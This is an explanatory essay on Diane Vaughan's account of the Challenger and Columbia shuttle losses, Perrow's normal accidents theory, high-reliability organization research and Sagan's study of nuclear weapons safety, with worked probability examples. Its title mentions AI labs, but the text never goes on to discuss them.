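# Diane Vaughan, normal accidents and high-reliability organizations: are disasters avoidable, and what does the debate say about AI labs?

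## How did Vaughan explain the Challenger disaster?

Sociologists and political scientists who study accidents in fields such as spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation disagree about whether an organization that runs dangerous technology can avoid disaster indefinitely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so intricate, and leave so little slack between their parts, that serious accidents are bound to happen. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures, hold that good organization can keep such technology safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views by studying the safety of American nuclear weapons, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to people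 who followed their organization's rules and came by small steps to accept a known fault.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after it lifted off from Florida on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket had failed. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each such joint against the hot gas inside, with the second as a backup to the first. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

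Investigators soon settled the technical cause, but the human cause remained unsettled. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission concluded that these managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, records that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident ever since.

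Vaughan at first believed that Challenger was a case of organizational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recalls choosing it for a book that already covered corporate crime and police abuses. Her definition of misconduct required rule-breaking, so she checked the three most controversial violations reported by the Commission against NASA's own procedures and found that all three actions complied. One concerned the "launch constraint" that Marshall had placed on the boosters in 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, then waived it before every flight. The commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a constraint of this kind called for an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed document that closed the review. Thirteen months into the project, Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis and started again.

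She then worked through unusually rich evidence for a study of this kind, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the people they questioned never testified before the Commission. Vaughan also conducted many interviews herself. In 1992, once she knew the technology well enough to ask something new, she interviewed the five key NASA managers in sessions of four to eight hours. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, appeared in 1996.

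### How the damage became acceptable

In November 1981, more than four years before the accident, engineers found after the second shuttle flight that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inch. They had expected no damage. They looked for a local cause and believed they had found and fixed it, and the next flight returned without a problem. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) calls this first acceptance of O-ring damage the critical decision, because the analysis behind it became the foundation for later ones.

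According to the Presidential Commission's chapter on the joint's history, Thiokol suspected that holes in the insulating putty let a jet of gas strike one spot on the ring. It calculated that such a jet could erode at most 0.090 inch, and it showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. Damage within that limit therefore counted as tolerable. The margin between the worst case and the test was 0.005 inch, and it depended on a theory of the damage that the engineers were still working out. In 1984 they began using higher air pressure to check the seals for leaks, a precaution that probably made matters worse because it seems to have blown more holes in the putty.

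The second ring was the backup to this margin. Tests had shown that the joint bent open under pressure, which could pull the second ring away from its seat, and in December 1982 Marshall formally stopped listing the joint as fully backed up. Yet several managers kept treating it as redundant in all but the worst combination of dimensions, and some engineering documents carried the old classification long afterwards. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying on a single seal later told investigators he had thought the second ring still counted as a backup. The episode fits Vaughan's account because nobody hid the reclassification, and it also shows how much a shared belief could differ from the paperwork that was supposed to govern it.

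In *System Effects* (2005), Vaughan explained why the accumulating damage did not break the belief by sorting the warnings into three types, according to how they looked at the time. Some were mixed, because a damaged flight was followed by clean ones. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too odd to recur. Later warnings became routine, because damage on flight after flight looked like the way the machine normally behaved. The Commission's flight-by-flight table fits this sequence fairly well. Two of the first nine flights came back with O-ring erosion or signs of heat, compared with twelve of the fifteen from February 1984 up to Challenger. Vaughan has also written that most launches had no booster anomalies, which is true only of the early years.

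Each safe return strengthened the belief, but the 24 returns by January 1986 should have given very little reassurance on their own. The following calculation is this report's, not Vaughan's or the Commission's. Suppose every flight carries the same independent risk of disaster. If the risk is 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the risk is a thousand times lower, at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.99999^24, or 99.98%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should therefore have ended up only 56% confident in the lower one. At a risk of 1 in 100, it would take about 300 straight successes before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. The engineers also had evidence from measurements and bench tests.

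### Three linked causes

Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. People inside an organization come to treat a departure from expected performance as acceptable, usually while following the rules. In some of her writings the term covers the whole outcome, and she calls the work group's part in it "the production of culture". Engineers identified new damage as a possible danger, analyzed it, found it to be within bounds and recorded it as an "acceptable risk", then applied those bounds to the next flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find that phrase on the booster charts and compared the practice to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on the charts for other shuttle parts. NASA required engineers to judge the risks that remained after every precaution, and they used the phrase to certify that they had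 done so.

Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at Johnson Space Center, told the Presidential Commission that the program had a system for logging every flight anomaly and reporting it upward. When he went back through the logs, he found that the booster project had not entered O-ring erosion, because it no longer considered erosion an anomaly.

The second cause, the culture of production, explains why the engineers kept going instead of stopping to find out what was wrong. This is Vaughan's term for the shared assumption that schedule, cost and procedure are a normal part of technical decisions. Her 1998 article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* traces it to the way NASA won support for the shuttle. Money was tight after the Apollo moon landings, so NASA won over Congress by promising a "space bus" that would fly often and largely pay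 for itself. The agency kept Apollo's demand for rigorous numbers but added accountability for cost and schedule, and then a mass of paperwork as it contracted out more of the work. Engineers did not see this as an attack on their standards, because their profession had trained them to expect compromise. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

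Vaughan argues that nobody outside the work group stepped in because of structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, without anyone concealing it. NASA's main safeguard was the Flight Readiness Review, which had four levels. Contractors certified their hardware at the lowest level, then project managers, the program manager in Houston and finally headquarters reviewed it in turn. The reviews were adversarial, and outsiders attended to find flaws, but Vaughan concluded that the process "ratified" the pattern it was meant to catch. Reviewers could attack only the analysis that the work group gave them. Engineers also repaired weaknesses between levels, so the case for flying grew stronger as it moved up. The presentation shrank as well, from a day of argument over thick packets of charts at the lowest level to two pages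 and ten minutes at the top.

The Commission looked at the same gap and blamed Marshall's managers for it. The evidence on this point makes it hard to choose between the Commission's account and Vaughan's. Aldrich testified that from early 1985 the reviews mentioned erosion only as another instance that gave no concern. Whoever chose that wording may have sincerely believed the problem was minor, or may have wanted to keep headquarters out of it.

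### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below anything in their experience. They arranged a telephone conference for that evening, hoping to reach a decision before the ground crew began the costly fueling. In their hurry, they divided up the charts and faxed them before going over them together. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part, with no video link.

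Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch below 53°F. The figure came from the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, when a lot of soot had got past the primary rings. But the charts also showed soot on a flight at 75°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly was asked to quantify the danger and said he could not. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights under the old one.

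Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again until, by Boisjoly's account, it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said that they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

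Vaughan saw the patterns of the previous years repeated that evening. The participants weighed the cold against an existing official judgment that the joint was safe. Concern for the schedule had shaped the meeting before it began, and the demand for numbers weakened a warning based on what engineers had seen directly. Because the participants were in different places and the line was muted for part of the discussion, people in Alabama and Florida did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that many people elsewhere expected to cancel the launch. Lund testified that the burden of proof had somehow reversed, so that Thiokol was trying to prove that the motor would fail.

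The data needed to link O-ring damage to cold already existed, but the engineers had compared only the flights with damage. After the accident, two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, plotted damage against temperature for all the launches and found the connection. Even the raw table suggests it. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had O-ring damage, and every flight listed as undamaged took place at 66°F or above.

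### Mistake or misconduct?

Vaughan thinks schedule pressure affected engineers and managers alike, by shaping what seemed reasonable before anyone weighed the pros and cons. She rejects the explanation that managers knowingly broke rules and gambled with lives to keep the schedule. Her best evidence is that the two groups had agreed for years. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the analyses that justified earlier flights. Vaughan also found that the Commission had called only seven of the fifteen working engineers on the conference to testify, and all seven had opposed the launch. This made the division between engineers and managers look sharper than it was.

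Some of Vaughan's corrections to the Presidential Commission's account are less secure than others. She faults the Commission for saying that Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called the joint design "unacceptable" in 1977, when he had applied the word to the option of changing nothing. But the historical chapter of the Commission's report gives Ray's wording correctly. It also cites a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray and signed by his branch chief, that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan could reply that Ray later helped carry out improvements and came to accept the risk, but the early objections were still stronger than her summary suggests.

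The sociologist Peter Meiksins (1997) raised a more general objection in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*. He found the book mostly persuasive, but argued that Vaughan's case against misconduct as the explanation too often amounts to insisting that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". A manager can follow a procedure precisely because it gives him cover. Vaughan allows that normalization may contribute to misconduct in other organizations, so it could have done so here too. Meiksins also thought that she had relatively little access to events inside Thiokol. If engineers there were willing to oppose a launch without hard data, perhaps they had been more worried, and for longer, than the documents show.

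Vaughan can partly answer this from the archive. Investigators questioned each participant separately about both the history of the joint and the final night, and she reconstructed the conference from the transcripts of all 34. The charts date from the years before the accident, so nobody wrote them to defend himself before an inquiry. Boisjoly's testimony to the Presidential Commission also supports her. He said one of his charts set out why Thiokol had kept flying, and he spoke of his "comfort basis" for doing so in normal conditions. But the Commission also found documents from 1985 in which some Thiokol staff voiced growing concern and frustration.

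The records are strong evidence against a plot sustained over years, and they make honest error the better explanation for the long run of decisions to fly. They are much weaker evidence about the half hour in Utah when four managers set aside their engineers' advice. We know what the managers privately believed mainly from what they said after seven people had died, and records showing that procedure was followed cannot settle the question. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to its interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

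## Can organizations run dangerous technology without disasters?

The engineers in Vaughan's account had years to think about a known fault. Charles Perrow was more concerned with accidents that unfold before anyone can understand them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. He wrote a paper for the President's Commission investigating the accident and set out the core of his theory in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

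### Perrow's theory

The accident probably began when a faulty valve let water into a purification system, and the main pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but two valves that workers had left closed after a routine test blocked the flow. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away. A light in the control room showed the valve as closed, but it registered only that a signal to close had gone out. The plant had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve.

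Emergency pumps then forced in water at high pressure. Pressure was falling in the reactor but rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates it, and no instrument directly measured the water level in the core. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that can damage the plant, so they cut the emergency flow to about half. More than half of the core melted. In his later encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone.

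He traced the accident to two properties of the plant. One was interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned or invisible ways. The other was tight coupling, the lack of slack between parts, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas designs from other makers allowed 15 or 30. Perrow combined the two properties in a grid, and these are some of his placements:

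| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, the damage spreads fast, but people can understand what has happened. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but these do little harm because someone can find another teacher or put off a decision. Nuclear plants have both unexpected interactions and damage that spreads fast, so Perrow expected them to have normal accidents, also called system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated.

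Perrow called such accidents "normal" because nobody can remove the possibility of them from the system, even though they may be quite rare. In 1981 he had estimated a higher frequency. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more in the next 400 reactor-years, or one for every 25 years that a reactor runs.

Most accidents fall outside Perrow's theory. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in an anticipated sequence, and Perrow thought organizations could prevent these accidents. He thought they kept happening because organizations were under pressure to produce, investigators blamed operators to protect others, and firms could pass the cost on to the public. He judged the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl avoidable and did not count them as system accidents.

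Even Three Mile Island's status as a normal accident is debatable. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the operators found the cause before it did any damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn the other plants, but the memo stalled inside the company until after Three Mile Island. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and some of the company's experts thought the memo's advice would cause a different problem. The company issued new instructions after the accident, but these also proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them a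 few months later.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins re-examined Three Mile Island and concluded that it was not a normal accident, according to Bourrier's (2011) history of the research that grew up in reply to Perrow, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*. Perrow's argument is convincing about the control room, where the operators could hardly have worked out what was happening, but much weaker about Babcock & Wilcox, which had a description of the problem in its files.

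Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need both central and local control, and he doubted that an organization could have both at once. Tight coupling requires central control because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity requires local control because only the operators closest to a small failure can work out what it is doing. Perrow concluded that if a system could kill hundreds of people in one accident or contaminate large areas, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it with simpler interactions and more slack.

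### Organizations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s the political scientist Todd La Porte, the physicist Gene Rochlin and the organizational researcher Karlene Roberts, all at Berkeley, noticed that some hazardous organizations were doing far better than Perrow's argument suggested. They Chose to study the federal air traffic control system, the power operations of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two Navy aircraft carriers in peacetime because all three had good records. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Bourrier notes that they never considered NASA a high-reliability organization.

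Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group found formal interviews and questionnaires of little use, because those methods assume the researcher already knows the basics of what is going on, so the group mostly watched people work. Over three years, three senior researchers joined the carriers for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another observed the bridge and the third learned how to launch and recover aircraft.

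High-reliability researchers saw on aircraft carriers what looked like an answer to Perrow's problem of central and local control. On ordinary days decisions followed the hierarchy, but in emergencies and at busy times they moved to whoever had the expertise. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the engineer Nancy Leveson, Dulac and colleagues doubt that this example carries over to other settings. They point out that the sailor can only abort, which is nearly always safe when there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing to avoid one collision may risk another.

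Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the project early, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the research into five traits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007). People in these organizations are preoccupied with failure, so they treat any lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. They are reluctant to simplify, and they worry when a new event looks familiar. Managers are sensitive to operations and watch front-line work closely. People are also committed to resilience, so they prepare to contain and recover from errors that nobody foresaw. Finally, they defer to expertise, letting the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

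Weick and Sutcliffe illustrate the traits with a fire in New Mexico in May 2000. The man in charge of a controlled burn rated its difficulty on the wrong scale, which made it look easier than it was. His crew was too small when the fire was more active than expected, and a dispatcher would not approve a fresh crew overnight. The fire escaped and destroyed 235 homes. Their reading is plausible, but after a disaster it is easy to find a trait that was missing. Roberts acknowledges that most studies in this field begin by picking organizations that seem reliable. To learn whether the traits prevent accidents, researchers would also have to look for them in similar organizations that failed.

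### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of the Berkeley researchers' view, which was that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". If they were right, the weapons should have been handled safely, because commanders had every reason to put safety first and had ample money, disciplined crews, constant training and many layers of backup. There had been no accidental nuclear war or accidental nuclear explosion, so Sagan looked at how close the country had come to either. If Perrow was right, he would find failures interacting in ways that nobody had planned for, and safety devices among the causes.

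On October 28, 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Nothing exploded at the expected time. The station had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real launch. According to high-reliability theory, overlapping radars should have caught the mistake, but the ones that could have checked the report were not operating. The warning system's managers should also have learned from the episode, but in November 1979 a training scenario again reached live warning displays, this time as a large Soviet attack.

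In the second case, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire in January 1968 and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. It had been flying near the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could find out whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. On the high-reliability view, this extra check should have made the warning system more dependable. But Sagan pointed out that the plane could have crashed on the base and set off one of its bombs. Commanders would then have lost contact with both the radar and the plane and received signs of a nuclear explosion, as they expected to at the start of a Soviet attack.

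Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, and he added to it. As Perrow summarizes the book, Sagan showed that people in risky systems have limited time and understanding, and that the military organizations involved had interests of their own. Those interests made training ineffective and often kept the organizations from learning from accidents or led them to draw the wrong lessons. Safety lost out to production pressures and "macho" values.

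These additions help Sagan explain the evidence, but Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that explanations based on interest groups and power replace Perrow's account instead of extending it. If an organization fails to learn because its members are protecting themselves, better incentives or outside inspectors might help, and the accident no longer looks like an unavoidable result of complexity.

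Leveson and colleagues call Sagan's collection of close calls masterful, but they note that it could show either how lucky the country was or how well its defenses worked. Nobody has a matching count of the occasions when the same safeguards worked. Sagan's cases are good evidence that backups can create new dangers and that the military learned poorly from its mistakes, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

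### When backups fail together

The Berkeley researchers listed redundancy, the use of backups so that one failure does not cause an accident, among the reasons for the safety they observed. Sagan later argued that it can do more harm than good. Much depends on whether the backups can fail for the same reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has two backups and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000. If a shared cause, such as a fire or a bad maintenance instruction, also disables both 1 time in 200, the chance of losing both becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001, which is about 0.0051, or 1 in 196. That is about fifty times the chance calculated without the shared cause. A third backup exposed to the same cause would hardly help, because the chance of losing all three would still be about 1 in 200.

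Believing in a backup can also encourage people to take risks, as NASA did when it relied on the shuttle's second O-ring. A backup can itself cause an accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

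Leveson and colleagues think the normal-accidents and high-reliability camps have been talking about different kinds of system. Backups work well against random failures of separate parts where there is plenty of slack, but they offer little protection against a design error because it affects every copy.

### Do the two theories compete?

In 1994, the main participants argued about Sagan's book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. La Porte's contribution was titled "A Strawman Speaks Up". According to Bourrier, he denied that the theories were rivals and said that his group's work could count as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow disagreed. He treated Sagan's book as an improvement on his own theory, and he has accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the organizations they studied to judge them objectively. La Porte and Rochlin wrote a joint reply to Perrow,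 and Sagan called for more attention to politics inside organizations in his own article.

La Porte had a point, because the two groups had started from different questions. Perrow wanted to know whether anyone could make certain systems completely safe, and the Berkeley group wanted to know how some organizations had so few accidents. Rochlin had already written that he regretted the label "high reliability" because it suggested that an organization had met a fixed standard. He would have preferred "reliability-seeking". But the theories do lead to conflicting advice about adding backups, whether central and local control can coexist, and how far to trust an organization to learn from its own mistakes.

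Leveson and colleagues criticize both sides. They object that Perrow's grid sorts whole industries, although engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design is. Perrow conceded in his book that he might have guessed at a system's properties from its accident record, which would make the argument circular. Aircraft are in the dangerous corner of the grid but crash very rarely, while mining is outside it and has always been dangerous. Perrow could answer that miners die mostly in component failure accidents, which his theory does not try to predict. The critics also treat chemical plants as part of the manufacturing that Perrow rated low-risk, but his grid puts these plants in the dangerous corner.

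Coupling may also change within one organization. In 1994 American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, and Scott Snook concluded that the operation had shifted between loose and tight coupling over time. Roberto (2008), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, concludes from this that managers should watch for moments when slack disappears.

The objections to the high-reliability research are more damaging, because they concern its best examples. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers built in slack, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. A carrier in peacetime can delay flights or send them elsewhere. If these systems are loosely coupled, their good records are not evidence against Perrow's theory. La Porte and a coauthor had also described the organizations they studied as having nearly complete technical knowledge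 and stable technology. Few companies that compete by introducing new products could be described that way. Safety is also the main purpose of air traffic control, so putting it first requires less sacrifice of other goals than it would in a business that has to sell something.

Leveson and her coauthors add that reliability is different from safety. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander was lost while descending to Mars. As expected, its legs gave off a brief signal when they unfolded, but the software treated this as a sign of landing and shut down the engines. Every part worked as specified, and the error lay in how the parts interacted. Backup copies of the software would have made the same mistake.

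Dulac and colleagues propose designing hazards out by using safer materials, simplifying the system and adding slack. This is closer to Perrow's position than they acknowledge. They write that redundancy is the only engineering solution he considers, but he also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to make them simpler and more loosely coupled. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often that will be possible at a price people will pay.

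### One accident or none at all

Some of the dispute also depends on how long organizations are observed. Suppose an organization has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, independently of other years. A researcher who visits for three years will probably see no serious accident. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With ten such organizations, it is over 99% for the same period.

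Now suppose better management cuts the yearly risk to 0.1%. The chance of an accident within 50 years falls to about 5% for one organization and 39% for at least one of the ten. That is a large improvement, but an accident somewhere is still a real possibility. So Perrow can be right that accidents will eventually happen, even if the Berkeley researchers are right that good organization can delay them for a very long time.

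Leveson and colleagues cite more than 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation as evidence against Perrow. Like the shuttle's 24 safe returns, that record is weaker evidence than it looks, since even with a 5% risk each year, there would be nearly a 5% chance of going 60 years without a detonation. Luck also affects how bad an accident is. After the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. Perrow explains that the other conditions for a disaster, such as the wind direction and an unwarned crowd nearby, were not all present.

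The acceptable level of risk therefore depends on the worst that one accident could do. Airlines become safer by investigating their crashes, and most people accept this way of improving safety. It makes no sense for a technology whose first serious accident could kill a large part of a city. Perrow's advice to give up some technologies is hardest to dismiss in such cases.

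## Does Vaughan think such disasters can be prevented?

Vaughan has given answers that seem to conflict. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she wrote that the disaster "can justifiably be classed as a normal accident" and called it the inevitable product of two complex systems, one organizational and one technical. In 2005, after NASA lost a second shuttle, she wrote that both losses "might have been prevented". Perrow denied in 1994 that Challenger was a normal accident, although Weick had treated it as a leading example of one, as Allinson (1998) noted in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book.

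### Was Challenger a normal accident?

Perrow was right by his own definitions. Challenger looks like a component failure accident, because NASA had formally accepted in 1982 that one failed seal could destroy the shuttle, and Thiokol's engineers had warned about the cold. Perrow's grid places space missions among the systems that will have normal accidents, but those systems also have ordinary component failures.

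Vaughan points out that the engineers were discussing complicated interactions that night, including the timing of the ignition pressure and the way the joint bent. This helps explain why they could not quantify the danger, but it does not mean that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

Her better argument is that NASA's organization was part of the system that failed. Nobody intended the bargain with Congress, the launch schedule and the review process to combine as they did. In her 2005 chapter, Vaughan drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied how actions in one part of a social system have unplanned effects elsewhere, often much later. This is close to Perrow's interactive complexity, but it has no equivalent of tight coupling. More than four years passed between the first O-ring damage and the disaster, and NASA could have stopped flying at any time, as it did over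 a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. If slow organizational failures count as normal accidents, Bhopal would count too, but Perrow didn't classify it as one.

The slow build-up is also why Vaughan thinks someone could have prevented the disaster, since it left more time to step in. The word "inevitable" was too strong on its own, but her two statements are consistent if it means "very likely, given the organization as it was". In 1996 she wrote that the participants were unlikely to have decided otherwise, given the cultures they belonged to. She can hold that view and still believe that a different organization would have decided differently. In her 2024 article, she suggests that even on the last night a more democratic discussion might have changed the outcome.

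Vaughan thinks that no organization can be free of mistakes, but that people can interrupt a gradual slide into disaster, and that reform makes another disaster less likely but still possible. A gradual slide gives people more time to act, but this helps only if somebody recognizes the danger, and by her account the people closest to the O-rings could not. Prevention then depends on changing the organization beforehand, as NASA tried to do after Challenger.

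### The loss of Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off in January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas entered through the damage and melted the wing's aluminum structure. Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

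Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles since the first flight. NASA had expected some tile damage even before that flight and had budgeted for repairs, so it treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA labeled such strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier ones of its kind and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after Columbia's flight.

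Engineers learned of the strike on Columbia the day after launch and asked for satellite images of the wing. Managers canceled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They told another group to show a "mandatory need" for images but did not explain how, and the engineers could hardly prove the danger without the images. A contractor used a computer model to estimate the damage, but the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated limits.

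The same sort of failure had recurred even though NASA had made many changes. The Presidential Commission had asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety staff, funded by the activities that staff was supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced the safety workforce and shifted more of its duties to contractors, and the International Space Station brought new deadlines. Vaughan concluded that NASA had acted on the Commission's lessons, but that the lessons were incomplete because the Commission had paid too little attention to culture and to the politicians who set the budget.

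It is hard to know how much the reforms helped. Vaughan acknowledges that after an accident nobody notices the mistakes that earlier changes prevented. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two disasters. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights would have been 0.99^87, or about 42%. That record could plausibly have happened whether the reforms did nothing or made the shuttle considerably safer.

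### Vaughan's part in the investigation

The board adopted much of Vaughan's theory, partly because she helped write its report. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident. She testified in April 2003, joined the staff and drafted the chapter "History as Cause". She also proposed an outline that treated NASA's political history, its organization and its decision-making as equal and connected causes. Gehman objected at first that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", but accepted the chapter once she had written it.

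The report is therefore not an independent test of her theory, and she admits that she stopped thinking critically about her own role while she worked there. But the investigators collected their own evidence. When Vaughan testified, she said there was no evidence yet that schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about Columbia, but an investigator in the field later found that it had.

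In her chapter, Vaughan also drew on both sides of the dispute about accidents. She argued that managers facing an unprecedented danger should loosen the hierarchy and let people improvise, citing Weick's study of the Mann Gulch forest fire, where most of the firefighters died after failing to drop the heavy tools they had trained to carry. She also cited Perrow and Sagan, who warned that a reform can create new ways to fail if it makes an organization more complex. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted that risk when it recommended a new technical authority, independent of the shuttle program's budget and schedule, to decide engineering questions.

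NASA struggled to carry out the advice about culture. In December 2003 it invited bids for a three-year program of cultural change, gave firms about a month to apply and wanted data on progress within six months. Vaughan saw this as another example of the culture of production. The winning contractor began with a staff survey that had a 40% response rate, then focused on training managers to listen and encouraging engineers to speak up.

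Vaughan suggested that NASA employ ethnographers, who study a group by spending long periods among its members, and replace them every year before they absorbed the agency's assumptions. A space station manager liked the idea but dropped it, fearing the results might conflict with the larger study. When another official asked her to help NASA change, she declined. She worried about a conflict of interest and about serving as a symbol, and she had no training in carrying out reforms. She also thought change could make another accident less likely but could "never prevent it".

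### Blame and power

Allinson complained that Vaughan had turned the people at NASA into cogs in a machine. She had written that their culture "scripted in advance" how they behaved at the teleconference, and he thought this relieved them of responsibility. He listed decisions that did not look like routine mistakes to him. NASA chose Thiokol's booster joint although, he said, it ranked last of four designs on engineering. The shuttle had no escape system for the crew, and nobody told the astronauts about the O-ring problem. The night before the launch, middle managers did not pass on the engineers' objections to senior officials, who later testified that they would have stopped the launch.

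Allinson overstates Vaughan's claim. She wrote that a different decision was "unlikely", and he treats this as if she had said it was impossible. Explaining why people acted as they did also does not excuse them, because each manager could still be to blame for a choice even if most would have made it. But some of Vaughan's evidence supports Allinson. She reports that top NASA officials purposefully weakened the internal safety system, which is hard to describe as a mistake that grew out of everyday work.

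The chapter she drafted for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board comes closest to an answer. It states that "individuals always must assume responsibility for their actions", but that resignations and transfers alone will not solve NASA's problems. The board edited her draft closely, so the wording may not be hers. The aftermath of Challenger supports the second point, since the managers responsible for the flawed decisions were transferred or retired early, and their successors repeated the pattern. Vaughan recalls a shared view at the board that any manager in Linda Ham's position would have turned down the engineers' request for images, as Ham did.

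The board also held the White House and Congress responsible for the budgets and schedules they had imposed. Spreading responsibility this widely can in effect leave nobody accountable, a problem the board recognized in NASA's own launch reviews, where everyone responsible had to sign.

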